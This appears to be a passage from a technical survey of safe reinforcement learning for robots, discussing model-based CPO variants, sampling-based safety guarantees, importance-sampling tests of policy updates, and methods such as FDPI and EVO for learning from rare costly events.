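A learned model of the environment can produce thousands of trajectories without running the robot, which reduces sampling error but adds model bias. Suppose this bias shifts the estimated cost return by 1, and σ is 10. Even 5,000 simulated trajectories then give a typical error of about 1, the same as 100 real ones. Using the model therefore reduces error for a user who can collect only 50 real trajectories per update, but increases it for one who can collect 500.

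*Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization* (Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner, 2021) combines CPO with simulated data. Several neural networks learn to predict the next state, and their disagreement is measured as the average KL divergence between their predictions. Each simulated trajectory starts from a recorded state and stops when the accumulated disagreement reaches a limit. If average disagreement is still too high, the algorithm mixes in more real data. For example, if disagreement is twice the allowed level, at least half the data must be real.

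On three simulated robot tasks, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer real samples than algorithms without a model. It also accumulated less cost than CPO before it found a safe policy with a given reward. The totals were 18,000 for the method and 527,000 for CPO when an ant robot had to avoid walls, and 58,000 and 100,000 when a running robot had to avoid a moving object. The method met the cost limit slightly less consistently during training, which Zanger and colleagues attribute to poor advantage estimates early on. These comparisons used only four seeds for the method and two for the others. In preliminary tests on Safety Gym, the method performed poorly, in part because the agent can't observe the full state.

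The ablation supports using disagreement between the networks to limit the length of simulated trajectories. In versions that followed a fixed schedule of lengths, the critics often lost accuracy, either temporarily or permanently. The benefit of adjusting the share of real data was less clear. Disagreement can't reveal an error that all the networks share. If the delivery robot has never passed a school at closing time, every network may wrongly predict an empty sidewalk.

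A recent successor, the algorithm in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026), draws several models consistent with the data and looks for a policy that meets the cost limit in all of them. This builds in a margin, because even the highest cost forecast must meet the limit. If the models' forecasts had independent errors with an SE of 1, the highest of five would average 1.2 above the true cost, and the highest of 20 would average 1.9 above it. The margin shrinks as more data bring the models into agreement.

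With high probability, every policy run during learning meets the limit on expected cost. The proof requires a known bound B on the error of the initial model and a starting policy that is safe under every model within that bound. It also needs enough samples for at least one model to be close to the truth everywhere. For a state with n dimensions, the sufficient number for a failure probability p is

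    M ≥ ln(p) / ln( 1 − exp( −n(B²/2 + φ) ) )

where φ grows as the required closeness becomes stricter. With n = 10, B = 1, φ = 1 and p = 0.05, M is about 10 million. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer models were enough in practice. They report safe, efficient learning in simulation and on real robots, where their version with neural networks makes the method practical but falls outside the proof.

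### Testing each step on separate data

CPO checks each step on the same batch that produced it, which introduces selection bias. A separate test batch removes this bias, using either new trajectories from the candidate policy or a held-out part of the current policy's data.

Running the candidate is the more accurate test because it measures the cost return directly, without a critic or any assumption about which states the policy will visit. With 50 trajectories and a σ of 10, a policy that is 2 over the limit has an average above the limit in 92 percent of tests. But a policy exactly at the limit also fails half the time, and 95 percent confidence that a policy is safe still requires a margin of 2.3.

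The test runs an untested policy, but CPO already runs every new policy for an entire batch, so a test that can stop early would reduce the exposure. Suppose a bad update raises the cost return to 20, against a limit of 10. After 10 trajectories the standard error is 3.2, so the average would exceed the limit 99.9 percent of the time. The algorithm could then return to the previous policy instead of collecting another 40 trajectories. The test would still be unacceptable when a single trajectory could injure someone.

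Reusing a test batch that passed as the next training batch would bring back some selection bias. For a policy exactly at the limit, the batches that pass underestimate its cost by 0.8 standard errors on average. The algorithm would need new trajectories to estimate the cost gap without this bias.

Using a held-out batch from the current policy avoids running the candidate, but the data then come from a different policy than the one being evaluated. Importance sampling corrects for this by multiplying each trajectory's cost by its probability under the candidate divided by its probability under the current policy. The environment's transition probabilities cancel, leaving a product of action-probability ratios, one per time step. The estimate is unbiased, but the product becomes extremely variable over long trajectories.

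For policies that draw actions from a normal distribution with fixed variance, a KL divergence of 0.01 in every state reduces the effective number of trajectories by a factor of exp(0.02T), where T is the trajectory length.

| Task | Trajectories | Steps in each | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Gather | 3,333 | 15 | 2,500 |
| Point-Circle | 1,000 | 50 | 370 |
| Ant-Circle | 200 | 500 | Less than 0.01 |
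| Humanoid-Circle | 50 | 1,000 | Almost 0 |

The full correction is therefore practical for the short tasks but useless for the long ones. Each cost can instead be weighted only by the actions that came before it, which helps with early costs but not with late ones. CPO's own forecast uses the current policy's states and only one action ratio at a time, so applying it to held-out data would add little variance. But if the algorithm holds out half its batch for this, the SE of the estimates used to choose the step rises by 41 percent.

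### Collecting more of the rare events

For rare costs, the type of data matters more than the amount. The delivery robot gets stuck for 1,000 seconds on 1.5 percent of its trips. If a simulator makes this ten times as likely and the algorithm gives each such trip one-tenth of its normal weight, the average is still 15 seconds, but the SE for 50 trips falls from 17 seconds to 5. Reaching that SE with ordinary trips would take nearly 12 times as many. The chance that the batch contains no stuck trip also falls, from 47 percent to 0.03 percent. This works only if the user knows how much the simulator changed the probability.

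Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, train a second policy to find costly events. They argue that a safer policy produces fewer violations to learn from, which worsens the estimates of danger and can make the policy less safe again. They prove that an upper bound on the relative error rises as the policy becomes safer, but not that the error itself rises. Part of the bound also remains even with unlimited data, although a plain average of independent trajectories would become exact.

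The effect depends on whether absolute or relative error matters. If a policy in Ant-Gather improves from 0.2 bombs per trajectory to 0.05, the SE falls from 0.032 to 0.016 under the earlier Poisson assumption, but it doubles as a fraction of the cost return, from 16 to 32 percent. The estimated gap to a fixed limit therefore becomes more accurate. The estimate of the cost gradient may still get worse, because a batch with only 10 bombs contains little information about which actions lead to them, and this is the main problem in tasks that allow no violations.

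The FDPI algorithm activates its second policy when more than 95 percent of recent states appear safe, and that policy then collects half of the data. It seeks violations while staying close to the main policy in KL divergence, which keeps the importance weights from collapsing toward zero. To limit variance, FDPI also omits the ratios for actions taken after the state in question.

Yang and colleagues tested FDPI on 14 Safety-Gymnasium tasks against several algorithms, including CPO. FDPI had the lowest average cost and nearly the highest reward. The most informative comparison is with FDPI without the second policy, since both versions used the same total number of samples. In most tasks, the full version's data contained about ten times as many violations as the other version's. In the four tasks where Yang and colleagues measured the accuracy of the danger estimates, the full version's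 errors clustered more tightly around zero. Late in training, its cost stayed close to zero, while the version without the second policy still had sudden cost increases. This is good evidence that better estimates can reduce violations, although FDPI learns from stored data and its update differs from CPO's.

In *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) try to make better use of the rare events already in the data. Their algorithm, EVO, fits a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to trajectory costs above the average. It adds a high quantile of this distribution to the predicted cost in a CPO-style constraint, which creates a margin that grows with the size of the tail. EVO also replays extreme samples more often during training. Gao and colleagues report fewer constraint violations than earlier methods,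 with competitive reward.

EVO reuses costs from earlier policies to obtain more extreme samples, multiplying each cost by an action-probability ratio. This multiplication is correct for estimating an average but not for fitting a tail. A cost of 1,000 that has become half as likely should count half as often, but the printed formula turns it into a cost of 500. The fit also needs some extreme costs, so it can't reveal a danger that no policy has encountered. FDPI's second policy can find such dangers, but Yang and colleagues intend it for simulators because it drives through hazards by design. The resulting cost estimates are only as reliable as the simulator.
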